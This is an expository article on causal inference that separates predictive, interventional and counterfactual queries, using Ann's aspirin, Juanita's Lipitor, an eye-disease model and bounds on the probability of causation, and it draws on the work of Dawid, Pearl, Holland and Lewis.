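# Predictive and Counterfactual Queries: Asking What Will Happen and What Would Have Happened

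## Four questions about one patient and her medicine

A predictive query asks about an outcome that the asker does not yet know, such as whether a medicine will cure a headache. A counterfactual query comes after someone has made a choice and seen the result, and it asks what would have happened in that same case if they had chosen differently. In conversation, people switch between the two without noticing, because "does aspirin work?" can mean either. But the two require different information, and data that answer a predictive query may not answer the matching counterfactual one.

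In the usual example, Ann has a headache and wonders whether aspirin will make it go away within half an hour. An hour later, she has taken the aspirin, the headache has gone, and she wonders whether the aspirin was the cause. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, use Ann to distinguish inference about the "effects of causes", which addresses her first question, from inference about the "causes of effects", which addresses her second. Courts mostly need the second kind of inference, but most experiments provide evidence for the first.

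### What is unknown in each question

Ann's two questions belong to a list of four that the statisticians Dawid and Musio (2021) ask about a single patient in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*. The patient is Juanita, a 55-year-old from a lawsuit over the cholesterol drug Lipitor and diabetes.

Suppose Juanita has started taking 80 milligrams of Lipitor a day. Is she likely to develop diabetes? This is a forecasting question, because the unknown is a future event. To answer it, we can find many people like Juanita who take the same dose, follow them, and calculate the proportion who develop the disease. Samples are rarely random, and some people die or lose contact before the study ends, but Dawid and Musio regard these as practical problems that statisticians have worked on for decades. They also note one philosophical difficulty, that the analyst has to treat the group's proportion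 as Juanita's own risk.

Now suppose that Juanita has diabetes and the asker does not know whether she ever took Lipitor, or how much, or for how long. Dawid and Musio call this kind of question backcasting. The unknown is again an event, but in the past. An analyst can use Bayes's theorem to combine the probability of diabetes if she took the drug, the probability if she did not, and a prior probability that she took it. Or the analyst can gather people like Juanita who have diabetes and count the Lipitor users among them.

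The result is the probability that Ann took aspirin given that she recovered, not the probability that aspirin cured her. Suppose 100 people get aspirin and 30 recover, while 100 go without and 12 recover. Of the 42 who recovered, 30 had aspirin, so a recovered person picked at random took it with probability 30/42, about 71%. The probability that aspirin cured that person may be lower, because some of the 30 might have recovered anyway. Laplace introduced this kind of calculation as a rule for the probabilities of "causes", as Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018) recall in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, and people have been misled by that word since.

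In the decision version, Juanita has not started Lipitor and is deciding whether to. She needs to forecast whether she will develop diabetes in each of two scenarios, only one of which will happen. One forecast is based on people who take the drug and the other on people who do not. But people who want the drug may differ in health from those who do not, and their health may affect their risk of diabetes even if they never get the drug. Comparing the groups then mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of these health differences.

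The last question is about attribution. Juanita took 80 milligrams of Lipitor a day for three years and developed diabetes. Did she develop it because she took the drug? Both events are known, and the only doubt is whether the first caused the second. Dawid and Musio think that even saying what this question means is a problem.

Forecasts and decision questions are both predictive queries, though much of the literature calls decision questions interventional queries. Attribution questions belong with counterfactual queries, because "Lipitor caused the diabetes" usually means that the patient would not have developed diabetes without Lipitor.

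### Potential outcomes

To state that reading exactly, statisticians give each person more than one outcome. Ann's potential outcomes are R₁, what happens to her headache if she takes aspirin, and R₀, what happens if she does not, with 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery. The theory assumes that both have definite values before she chooses and her choice only reveals one of them. Four pairs are possible, because Ann may recover either way, neither way, only with aspirin, or only without it. "The aspirin cured Ann" then means that she took it and that R₁ = 1 and R₀ = 0.

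Nobody can observe both outcomes in the pair. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and discussed its limits. Someone who flicks a light switch off and on will feel she has seen both outcomes, because she assumes that the room and the wiring stay the same between flicks. A fourth-grader who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend the same year on the old one. Ann's case is closer to the fourth-grader's, because if she skips the aspirin next time, she will be treating a different headache.

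Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. "If Ann had not taken two aspirins" does not specify what she would have done instead. She might have taken none, as Dawid and colleagues point out, or three, or two paracetamol tablets, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head. Each alternative has its own potential outcome, so the answer to "was it the aspirin?" may depend on which alternative we compare.

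### How the aspirin trial helps Ann choose

Ann can decide whether to take aspirin without knowing her pair of potential outcomes. Suppose researchers have run a very large, well-conducted randomised trial on people who respond to aspirin much as she does, and 30% of those who got aspirin recovered, compared with 12% of those who did not. Dawid and colleagues have her reason that if she takes the aspirin, she will be just like the people in the treated group, so her chance of recovery is 30%. If she doesn't take it, she will be like the untreated group, and her chance is 12%. Other things being equal, she should take it. They admit that this does not quite answer her question, which was whether aspirin will cause the headache to disappear, but it is all the guidance she needs.

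The argument depends on who decided which people got the aspirin. Holland points out that the average of R₁ over everybody need not equal its average over those who happened to take aspirin. If the experimenters assign treatment at random, however, who gets aspirin has nothing to do with anybody's potential outcomes. The treated group's 30% then estimates the share of all such people with R₁ = 1, and the untreated group's 12% estimates the share with R₀ = 1. The difference of 18 percentage points estimates the average causal effect. Holland warns that where effects vary widely, this average may poorly describe the effect on any particular person, however carefully researchers estimate it.

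### Forecasts and decision questions

Outside a trial, people decide for themselves whether to take a tablet, so their decisions are evidence about their condition. As Dawid and colleagues observe, someone who sees Ann take aspirin might reasonably infer that her headache is bad. A made-up population consistent with the trial's results shows how much this can matter.

| Headache | Share of all headaches | Recover with aspirin | Recover without | Share of sufferers who take aspirin |
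|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Severe | 50% | 20% | 4% | 90% |

In a randomised trial, half of each group has mild headaches and half has severe ones. With aspirin, 30% recover (the average of 40% and 20%), and without it 12% do (the average of 20% and 4%). When people choose for themselves, 90% of those who take aspirin have severe headaches, so 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22% of them recover. Of those who don't take it, 90% have mild headaches, so 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 4% = 18.4% recover.

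Someone who sees a stranger take an aspirin should put the stranger's chance of recovery at 22%. This is a forecast, the probability of an outcome given what the observer has seen, when nobody intervenes. A nurse who plans to give aspirin to the next person with a headache, regardless of what that person would have done unprompted, faces a decision question and should expect recovery in 30% of cases. Both figures are correct, but using one in place of the other is a mistake. A reader of pharmacy records who subtracted 18.4% from 22% to find the effect of aspirin would credit the drug with 3.6 percentage points instead of 18.

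Without aspirin, the takers would have recovered in only 5.6% of cases (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20%). With it, they recovered in 22%, a gain of 16.4 points. The records show a difference of only 3.6 points because they compare the takers with people whose headaches were mostly mild and cleared in 18.4% of cases without aspirin. That rate is 12.8 points higher than the takers' would have been without the drug, and 16.4 less 12.8 leaves 3.6. If every severe sufferer took aspirin and no mild one did, both groups would recover in 20% of cases and aspirin would look useless.

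Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a common cause of the action and the outcome makes people who act differ from people who do not. Here the common cause is severity, which makes people more likely to take the medicine and also prolongs the headache. Dawid and Musio describe a doctor who gives one of two equally good treatments to the patients he considers sicker, so that treatment will look worse in his records.

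An analyst whose records include severity can repair the comparison by working within each kind of headache and then weighting by how common each kind is. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x) for an intervention that sets something to x, as opposed to merely finding it at x. In that notation the calculation is

P(recover | do(aspirin)) = Σ P(recover | aspirin, severity) × P(severity) = 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.30,

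where the sum runs over mild and severe. The same sum for people without aspirin gives 12%, so the records now agree with the trial. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses this formula as his basic example, and he is frank about what it rests on. It is right only if severity is the sole common cause, and in a problem with just these three variables no pattern in the records could confirm or refute that. The analyst has to know, or be willing to assume, how people came to take their aspirin.

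Ann knows more than the onlooker because she can feel how bad her headache is, and her wish for an aspirin gives her no further information. Her figures are 20% and 4% if the headache is severe, and 40% and 20% if it is mild. She should take the tablet in either case.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished the two directions of causal inquiry while discussing whether mercury cures a certain disease. He thought the effects of causes "far more accessible to our study" than the causes of effects, so he expected to learn more from trying a remedy than from looking for something that recoveries have in common. Recovery depends on many influences, so some patients will take mercury and stay ill because other influences are missing, and some will recover without it. Mill also doubted that trying the remedy would settle the question. No two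 patients are alike in every respect but one, so a physician who gives mercury cannot separate its effect from those of other influences. Randomised trials, which statisticians developed in the twentieth century, get round this objection by comparing averages instead of perfectly matched pairs.

Holland turned Mill's remark into something like a policy for statisticians. He thought the place for statistics to contribute was in measuring the effects of causes, and he acknowledged that this emphasis ran against older analyses of causation, which started from the effect and looked for its cause.

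Pearl sorts questions into three levels, each with its own kind of probability. The first is seeing, or association, written P(y | x), the probability of an outcome among cases where one observes x. In the aspirin population, the probability of recovery among people seen taking aspirin is 22%. The second is doing, or intervention, written P(y | do(x)), which is 30% for aspirin in the same population. The third is imagining, or counterfactuals, written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had x been the case, given that in fact x′ and y′ were. Pearl's example of a question on this level is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?", and neither 22% nor 30% is the answer. Dawid and Musio place forecasting and backcasting on the level of seeing and decision on the level of doing, which leaves attribution for the level of imagining.

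A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer decision questions and make forecasts, but information from a lower level does not in general settle questions on a higher one. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to double a price. Its sales records alone will not show what customers would do, because past price rises happened under different circumstances. A controlled experiment by itself cannot answer a retrospective question either, because nobody can go back to the patients who took a drug and see how they would have fared without it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, named the scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy, and it is now widely used. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still includes the table with the same two questions about aspirin.

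### Why choosing may need only predictions

Philip Dawid has long argued that it is a mistake to start from counterfactuals when choosing an action, even if they sit at the top and everything else follows from them. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) called counterfactual arguments "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for working out the likely effects of an action, and he has since built a full theory on that view. The most detailed version is in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020), where the person with the headache is Dawid himself, but the argument works equally well for Ann.

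Ann can take the aspirin or not. For each option she has a probability distribution over how long the headache will last, P₁ if she takes the aspirin and P₀ if she does not. L(y) measures how much she minds a headache that lasts y minutes. The expected loss of taking the aspirin is the average of L(y) under P₁, and the expected loss of not taking it is the average under P₀. She should pick the option with the smaller expected loss. She can choose any L, including one that also depends on the action, for example if she hates swallowing tablets. Whatever L she chooses, P₁ and P₀ are the only facts about the world that the calculation uses.

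Potential outcomes would add only how R₁ and R₀ are related in the same person. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) models the logarithm of the headache's duration as a normal variable under each option, with a mean for aspirin, a mean for no aspirin, and a correlation ρ between the two random errors. Changing ρ changes the model of Ann's potential outcomes but doesn't change P₁, P₀, or her best choice. Ann also cannot learn ρ from data, because nobody ever observes both outcomes in one person.

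Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reach the same conclusion by considering missing information. If a doctor does not know whether Ann's headache is mild or severe, guessing at its severity gains nothing, because the doctor would have to average over the possibilities, and the average is the overall 30% with aspirin and 12% without. They argue that the same reasoning applies to her pair of potential outcomes, which the doctor also does not know. In their example, patients of a certain kind recover in 49% of cases with treatment and 21% without. If all of them are treated, 49% recover, compared with 35% if a random half are treated. No rule that uses the same information about the patients can beat 49%. They allow one exception, which they consider very special, where the mechanism is fully deterministic and doctors understand it completely, so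 both outcomes would be known in advance.

P₁ and P₀ are still not easy to find. For Dawid they come from people whom Ann regards as similar to herself, with headaches similar to hers, so if her headache is severe she should look at severe ones. She could equally well use her own past headaches, treated and untreated, and might get different figures, so Dawid concludes that there is no objective P₁. Confounding is as much a problem for his theory as for any other. To use ordinary records, Ann has to assume that people who chose aspirin recover at the same rate as people who were given it by somebody else. In the made-up population, this assumption is false overall (22% against 30%) but true within severe headaches and within mild ones.

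Dawid also objects to researchers' habit of calling P₁ and P₀ "counterfactual distributions". He calls them hypothetical, because before Ann has chosen, neither option is contrary to fact. Her question becomes counterfactual only once she has taken the aspirin and asks what would have happened if she hadn't.

In *Comment*, published in the same journal as the 2000 paper, Pearl agreed that statisticians can solve many problems about the effects of causes without counterfactuals. He added that one can also prove De Moivre's theorem without imaginary numbers, yet nobody proposes to remove complex analysis from the textbooks. His more serious objection was that practical decisions usually start from something observed, such as a patient's symptoms, which the decision may then change. He argued that taking such observations into account leads to the kind of query Ann asks after her recovery. In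 the same discussion, James Robins and Sander Greenland thought that Dawid had focused too narrowly on randomised experiments in which every subject complies.

Pearl conceded in a parenthesis that decision trees could handle such decisions, given detailed models of how things unfold or time-indexed data for every possible set of observations, so the disagreement about decisions is smaller than it sounds. Suppose Ann took a tablet an hour ago, still has her headache, and is considering another. Records of people who took one tablet, stayed unwell, and then did or did not take a second would be enough to guide her without any counterfactuals, provided that confounding did not bias the comparison. Dawid covers such sequences of actions in his 2014 overview. Pearl's point has force where nobody has collected such records and a model of the mechanism has to replace them. On simple decisions like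 Ann's, Dawid seems to have the better argument.

Researchers still disagree on the related question of whether a doctor should take into account what the untaken treatment would have done. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that when the outcome is death, doing so will in general lead to more deaths. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) aims to provide axioms for this approach.

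The two camps are closer on attribution. Pearl wrote Ann's later question as the probability that her headache would have stayed without aspirin, given that she took aspirin and the headache went away. He challenged Dawid to express it without counterfactual language. Seventeen years later, Dawid and colleagues wrote that there was currently no alternative to potential outcomes for studying the causes of effects.

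## Counterfactual queries: keeping what was observed and changing the choice

Potential outcomes define Ann's later question but do not give her a way to answer it. She has seen that R₁ = 1 and needs to know what this implies about R₀. Pearl's method models how recovery happens, so that both outcomes follow from the same facts about her and her headache.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and of background factors, which are the unobserved features of the case. It also has a probability distribution over the background factors. Given the values of these factors, the equations determine every other variable, so the model's only uncertainty is about the background factors.

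A standard textbook example concerns an eye disease and a hospital that gives a treatment at random to half of its patients. The model has two equations:

T = V

B = T × U + (1 − T) × (1 − U)

T is 1 if the patient gets the treatment, and B is 1 if the patient goes blind within a day. V is a fair coin toss. U is 1 for the 1% of patients who have a rare condition that the doctor cannot detect in time. The second equation reduces to B = U for a treated patient, so the treatment blinds only people with the condition. It reduces to B = 1 − U for an untreated patient, so people without the condition go blind if they are not treated.

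| Treatment | Rare condition | Share of patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.5% | Blind |
| Yes | No | 49.5% | Sees |
| No | Yes | 0.5% | Sees |
| No | No | 49.5% | Blind |

Without further information about a patient, the forecast is a 50% chance of blindness, the sum of the two "Blind" rows. To answer a decision question, the analyst replaces the equation for T with the chosen value and leaves the other equation and the distribution of U unchanged. This is what Pearl's do-operator means in such a model. Under do(T = 1), B equals U and 1% of patients go blind, while under do(T = 0), 99% do. Dawid and Musio stress that analysts should not take this operation for granted, because in each real problem they have to argue that the intervention would leave the rest of the system unchanged.

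In this model, a patient's potential outcome is U with treatment and 1 − U without it, so every patient would go blind under exactly one of the two options.

### The three steps

Suppose a patient received the treatment and went blind. Would she have kept her sight without it? Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. The patient had T = 1 and B = 1, and only the top row of the table fits, so U = 1. Beforehand, the probability that she had the rare condition was 1%. Now it is 100%.
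2. Change the action. Replace the equation for T with T = 0, and keep the equation for B and the updated value of U.
3. Recompute the outcome. B = 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so she would have kept her sight.

The probability that she would have gone blind without treatment is therefore 0. Before the outcome was known, the same two equations gave a probability of 99%, so the doctor was right to treat her.

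The order of the steps matters. Setting T = 0 first and then selecting the patients who went blind would pick out those without the rare condition, but this patient has it.

In general, if f(x, u) is the outcome that action x produces when the background factors equal u, the two kinds of probability are

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(u), summed over every u for which f(x, u) = y,

P(y_x | evidence) = Σ P(u | evidence), summed over the same values of u.

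The equation f and the list of values are the same in both lines. Only the weights change, from the distribution of background factors in the population to their distribution given what happened in this case.

Sometimes the evidence leaves more than one possibility. *What is a Counterfactual*, an introductory essay, describes a casino game in which a player names a number from 1 to 6, the dealer rolls a die, and the player wins if her number is within 1 of the roll. Mary plays 2 and loses, and a bystander remarks that she should have played 4. Before the roll, playing 4 has a 1/2 chance of winning, since it wins on 3, 4 or 5, and playing 2 has the same chance. But Mary's loss shows that the roll was 4, 5 or 6, and playing 4 would have won on two of these, so her chance of winning would have been 2/3. The bystander is therefore right about this round, though the same advice would not have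 improved her chances before the roll.

With more variables, the bookkeeping becomes tedious, and Pearl's twin network lets ordinary probability software do it. The diagram has one copy of the variables for the actual world and another for the imagined one, joined by the background factors they share. For the eye patient it is

V → T → B ← U → B′ ← T′

where the primes mark the imagined world and no arrow enters T′ because the analyst sets it. The analyst enters T = 1 and B = 1 on the left and T′ = 0 on the right, and the software passes the information through U to B′. The price is a model of about twice the size. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, also object that the construction relies on a rapidly growing number of assumptions about how variables in different worlds relate, none of which anyone can test.

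### Why a prediction cannot answer "what if I had acted differently?"

The eye patient shows the two answers coming apart in one example. The general argument goes as follows.

1. Someone who asks "What if I had acted differently?" knows what she did and what happened.
2. What happened depended partly on background factors, so it is evidence about their values in her case.
3. She is asking about that same case, so the factors keep those values when the action changes.
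4. A prediction made beforehand averages over all the values that the factors might have had.
5. The prediction therefore leaves out evidence that bears on her question, and will usually give her the wrong number.

We can test a method for answering counterfactual queries by applying it to the choice that was actually made. The hospital treated the blind patient, so the method must give the result that she would have gone blind if treated. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists composition among the properties that hold in every structural causal model. Composition guarantees this result because it means that setting a variable to the value it already had changes nothing else. The prediction for treatment, however, is a 1% chance of blindness. If using the prediction gives the wrong answer for the action the patient received, there is no reason to trust it for the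 one she did not.

The do-notation has no way to use the outcome observed under one treatment as evidence about what would have happened under another. P(sees | do(T = 0), blind) is the probability that a patient sees, given that the doctor withheld treatment and the patient then went blind, which is zero and uninformative. In *On Tim Maudlin’s Review of The Book of Why* (2019), a post on his blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl confirms that some counterfactual statements have no equivalent in do-terms. His examples include questions about the cause of one person's death and whether an employer discriminated by sex in hiring, which depends on the route by which sex affected the decision.

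The most disputable claim is that the background factors keep their values. *What is a Counterfactual* describes a dealer who rolls with a different hand depending on the number the player names. If Mary had played 4, he would have made a different roll. Her loss reveals nothing about that roll, so her chance of winning would have been 1/2. With that dealer, the prediction does answer the retrospective question. Records of a thousand tables could not distinguish him from a dealer who always uses the same hand, because players who name 4 win half the time with both.

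Background factors can also carry over only in part. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) has an example in which 90% of patients with a disease survive. In its model, 89% of patients survive in both the actual world and a parallel one, and 1% survive only in the actual world. A patient who has survived would then also survive in the parallel world with probability 0.89/0.90, or about 99%. That probability would be 90% if the two worlds shared no background factors and 100% if they shared all the relevant ones. The argument against predictions therefore needs only some of the background factors to carry over. If none do, the counterfactual outcome is a new draw from the same distribution.

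### A forecaster who knows every background factor

One might reply that the eye patient's doctor knew too little. If a quick test had revealed the rare condition, he would have predicted blindness with treatment and sight without it, and he would say the same after the event. In the formulas above, P(u) would already be 1 for the correct u, so no later evidence could change it.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't remove the need for counterfactuals. This doctor knows what would happen to this patient under each action, so he knows both of her potential outcomes, including the one that will never occur. He therefore already has the answer to the counterfactual question, and he can skip the first of the three steps because he has nothing left to infer.

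Most people who look back learn about the background factors largely from the outcome, which comes too late for the forecast. Dawid and Musio also doubt that a complete set of factors is realistic, since a list that fully determined whether Juanita develops diabetes would have to be "fantastically rich". If part of the outcome is pure chance, such a list may not exist.

An intermediate case shows that a counterfactual can be tested. Suppose a test for the rare condition exists but takes two days, by which time an untreated patient would usually be blind. The doctor treats her, she goes blind, and he concludes that she had the condition and would have kept her sight without the treatment. If the test then comes back negative, both his conclusion and the model he used are wrong.

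### When the pill is taken but the outcome is unknown

Suppose a friend sees Ann take an aspirin and leaves before finding out whether it worked. He wonders whether her headache would have gone away without it. His question is worded as a counterfactual query and reverses an action she took, but he has no observed outcome to learn from.

The three steps still apply, with the action as the only evidence. Since 90% of takers in the made-up population have severe headaches, hers is probably severe too, and changing the action to no aspirin gives the takers' recovery rate of 5.6%. The trial's 12% is the wrong figure for the friend because it treats Ann as a random sufferer, when her choice has shown that she probably isn't one. Statisticians call the corresponding comparison, here between 22% with aspirin and 5.6% without, the effect of treatment on the treated. *Causal programming* (2018) gives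 the general formula for cases like this one:

P(y_x | x′) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x′).

Here x′ is the action the person took, x is the alternative, and z is the severity of the headache. This is the adjustment formula from the aspirin records, except that the weights are the mix of severities among people who took aspirin instead of among everyone.

Ordinary records that include severity are enough for this calculation if severity is the only common cause. Researchers could also answer the question with an experiment. They could stop people who are about to swallow a tablet, take the tablet away from a random half, and let the rest go ahead. About 5.6% of the people who lost their tablets would recover. This answers a decision question about a particular group, so a prediction about the right group can answer the friend's question, even though Pearl's scheme puts it on the level of imagining.

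Habib and colleagues build their alternative to the twin network from a diagram that splits the action in two. One half is what the person did, with arrows coming in from its causes, and the other is the value that the analyst fixes, with arrows going out to its effects. The diagram then contains, in a single world, the aspirin that Ann took and the recovery she would have had without it. In their experiments, inference ran about 35% faster in programs built this way than in twin networks. But the diagram leaves out the recovery she actually had with the aspirin, because everything downstream of the action depends on the fixed value.

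That missing variable becomes important when Ann rings her friend to say that the headache has gone. Mild headaches respond better to aspirin, so her recovery makes a mild one more likely. Of the 22% of takers who recover, 18 points come from severe headaches and 4 from mild ones, so the chance that hers was severe falls from 90% to about 82%. Dawid and Musio describe a version of the three steps, which Dawid first suggested in 2000, where a factor such as severity is common to both worlds and the remaining luck operates independently in each. On that assumption, Ann would have recovered without aspirin with probability

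0.82 × 4% + 0.18 × 20% ≈ 6.9%.

But if her headache was about to fade anyway, that feature should carry over too, which would raise the figure. The records do not include this feature, and no experiment on the two treatments could reveal it. The data were enough to answer the friend's first question, but answering the second also requires an assumption about unrecorded features like this one.

### Yesterday's result and tomorrow's dose

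People often ask what would have happened because they have a similar choice to make next. A patient who reacted badly to yesterday's dose wants to know what a different dose would have done mainly because she has to choose one for tomorrow. In *The meaning of counterfactuals*, a 2006 letter to Pearl's blog, Patrik Hoyer argued that this question about the future is the only one anyone needs to answer. Decision-makers want the probability of a future outcome given an action and a context, which is an ordinary do-probability.

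Hoyer tested his claim on an example from Pearl's book. Pearl asked what demand to expect if we set the price of a good to p₁, given that its current price is p₀, and he called this a counterfactual. Hoyer added tomorrow's price and tomorrow's demand to the model, with the same equations and the same unobserved causes as today's. He then asked what tomorrow's demand will be if we set tomorrow's price to p₁, having seen p₀ today. The answer is the same, and nothing in Hoyer's question is contrary to fact.

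The number is the same because Hoyer let today's unobserved causes act again tomorrow. Suppose a tablet lowers a patient's blood pressure by one point per milligram, plus a background factor U that averages zero. Yesterday she took 10 milligrams and her pressure fell by 16 points, so U was 6. Had she taken 20 milligrams, it would have fallen by 26, whatever the source of U. The fall her doctor should expect if she takes 20 tomorrow does depend on the source. If U is a lasting sensitivity to the drug, the answer is also 26. If U came from an unusually restful day, it is 20. If 4 of the 6 points were sensitivity and 2 were rest, it is 24.

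Dawid and Musio explain why the background factors would normally include both permanent features of a person and features of the occasion, which vary. If all the factors were permanent, the same treatment would produce the same result in a person every time, which is unreasonable in most contexts. A forecast for tomorrow should therefore use what we learned yesterday about the patient, but not what we learned about yesterday's circumstances. A counterfactual about yesterday uses both.

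In his reply to Hoyer, Pearl put his earlier objection to Dawid into symbols. The expression P(y | do(x), z) refers to doing x and observing z afterwards. Someone who first observes z and then considers x needs P(y_x | z) instead, and the two agree only when x has no effect on z. The eye hospital example shows how much they can differ. If the hospital treats everyone and we then select the blind patients, 100% of them are blind. But of the patients who are blind when the hospital assigns treatment by its usual coin toss, only 1% would have been blind had everyone been treated, because nearly all of them went blind for lack of treatment. As he had with Dawid, Pearl made an exception for models with a separate variable for each point in time, such as Hoyer's.

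Hoyer was largely right about decisions. A question about tomorrow is a predictive query even if the answer uses yesterday's result, and anyone who can say which background factors persist can ask it without counterfactuals. He also doubted that people need to know the cause of a particular past event, except to help predict the future. Peter Ladkin, who devised a method of accident analysis, replied in the comments that accident investigators do need to know. In his experience, no two accidents are causally identical, so investigators cannot replace their question with one about the next accident. His method uses the philosopher David Lewis's account of what makes something a causal factor.

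### Lewis's closest possible worlds

Lewis opened his book *Counterfactuals* (1973) with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." Arregui's survey chapter *Counterfactuals* (2025) starts from the same sentence and Lewis's account of its meaning. On this account, the sentence is true if kangaroos topple over in the possible worlds where they have no tails and which otherwise resemble ours as closely as that change allows.

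Lewis's theory covers more than counterfactual queries as defined here. Philosophers use "counterfactual" for conditionals about hypothetical possibilities in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot," which isn't about how an observed outcome for a particular cat would have changed. For Ann or the eye patient, however, Lewis's theory and Pearl's three steps address the same question, so they can be compared directly.

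Lewis and Pearl both keep the actual case and alter one thing, but they differ in how they decide what else stays the same. For Lewis it depends on overall resemblance between worlds, and for Pearl on the equations and the background factors. Consider two worlds in which the blind patient got no treatment. In one, she still has the rare condition, and she sees. In the other, she doesn't have it, and she goes blind, as she actually did. The first world matches ours in her medical condition and the second in her blindness, so judging overall resemblance requires a rule about which match counts for more. Pearl's three steps supply a rule by keeping whatever the action does not affect and recalculating whatever it does.

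Lewis's definition has no inference step because it makes the truth of a counterfactual depend on what the actual world is like, whether or not anyone knows. The patient's doctor doesn't know which of several worlds is actual, so he uses the outcome to narrow them down. If several remain, as with Mary's three possible rolls, he finds the closest alternative to each and averages the results. This gives him a probability, whereas Lewis's definition gives true or false.

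Lewis needed to restrict backtracking, which means reasoning from a changed event to changes in its causes. *The Non-Occurrence of Events*, a philosophical paper on causation, uses the example of a penalty kick. If the striker had not taken the shot, the keeper would not have dived. Someone might also say that if the keeper had not dived, the striker could not have taken the shot. That inference is reasonable in ordinary conversation, but as a test of causation it would make the dive a cause of the shot. The paper therefore follows Lewis's later work in excluding backtracking from the counterfactuals that define causation. Pearl's second step excludes it automatically, because deleting the equation for the action cuts the action off from its causes.

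Some people do want the backtracking answer. *Counterfactual Spaces* gives the example of a student who attended a revision class and who, if we turned back time, would attend again with a probability of about 81%. This probability reflects how far the student's attendance depended on circumstances that might have gone differently without anyone intervening.

Dawid and Musio think that Lewis's closest world "only shifts, not solves, the problem" of choosing the counterfactual, and they doubt that any general rule will solve it. Their example is the lawsuits in which American states claimed that many lives would have been saved if tobacco companies had published what they knew about the dangers of smoking. The states wanted compensation for extra health costs. But if the companies had published, many people would have stopped smoking and lived longer, and they might have cost the health services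 more over those longer lives. By the three steps, the companies' silence could then turn out to have saved the states money. The claim seems to require a world in which people live exactly as long as they did but in better health. That means holding lifetimes fixed even though the companies' decision affected them, and Dawid and Musio do not see how a structural causal model could accommodate it. They regard the choice of what the two worlds share as a matter of imagination, not science, and think it depends on the purpose of the question.

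## Why even a perfect trial gives a range and not an answer

The eye patient's doctor could say exactly what would have happened to her without treatment because the example came with its equations. Nobody has the equations for Ann's headache. An analyst has a trial in which 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without it, and we can suppose that the trial was so large and well run that both figures are exact. He wants to know the probability of causation, which is the probability that Ann would not have recovered without the aspirin, given that she took it and recovered:

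PC = P(R₀ = 0 | took aspirin, R₁ = 1).

Suppose for now that Ann is like the people in the trial, and that the analyst learns nothing new about her headache from her decision to take a tablet. Then conditioning on her having taken aspirin doesn't change the probability, and he needs only P(R₀ = 0 | R₁ = 1).

### One unknown number

Dawid and colleagues sort people like Ann into four groups by whether they would recover with aspirin and whether they would recover without it. They write x for the share who would recover only with aspirin. Given x, the trial's two recovery rates determine the shares in the other three groups.

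| | Would stay ill without aspirin | Would recover without aspirin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover with aspirin | x | 0.30 − x | 0.30 |
| Would stay ill with aspirin | 0.88 − x | x − 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |

A share cannot be negative, so x is at most 0.30 because one cell is 0.30 − x, and at least 0.18 because another is x − 0.18. The other two cells don't narrow this range. Ann recovered with aspirin, so she is among the 30% of people in the top row. The aspirin cured her if she is also among the share x who would have stayed ill without it. Her probability of causation is therefore x/0.30, which lies between 0.18/0.30 = 60% and 0.30/0.30 = 100%.

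Counting people gives the same result. Aspirin raised the number of recoveries from 12 in 100 to 30, so it must have cured at least 18 of the 30. If it also kept some people ill who would have recovered without it, it must have cured that many more. At the extreme, it cured all 30 and prevented the recovery of all 12. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because each participant shows only one outcome, so changing x would not change anything the researchers count.

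The general formula, on the same assumptions, is

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, P(no recovery | untreated) / P(recovery | treated)),

where RR is the risk ratio, the recovery rate with treatment divided by the rate without it. Ann's risk ratio is 30/12 = 2.5, so the lower bound is 1 − 1/2.5 = 60%. For the upper bound, 0.88/0.30 is more than 1, so the formula gives 100%. The upper bound is lower than that only if the two recovery rates add up to more than 100%. If 90% recovered with a treatment and 50% without it, the range would run from 44% to 56%.

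The formula applies to harms as well as cures. If a drug more than doubles the risk of an illness, the lower bound is above 50%, so the drug probably caused the illness in a patient who took it and fell ill. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so experts often cite a risk ratio of 2 as the threshold for proof. But the drug may still be the probable cause when the risk ratio is below 2. If a drug raises a risk from 10% to 16%, the probability of causation could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%.

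Musio and Dawid (2023), in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, apply the formula to a COVID-19 vaccine and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Sven is 20 and is deciding whether to have the vaccine. His chance of developing myocarditis within 28 days of vaccination is about 3 in 10,000. Anders, also 20, had the vaccine and developed myocarditis, and the probability that the vaccine caused it is at least 97%. Both figures come from the same Nordic data. They are compatible because myocarditis is rare in young men after vaccination but far rarer without it, so a case that follows vaccination was very likely caused by the vaccine. But the data are observational, so the 97% figure assumes no confounding.

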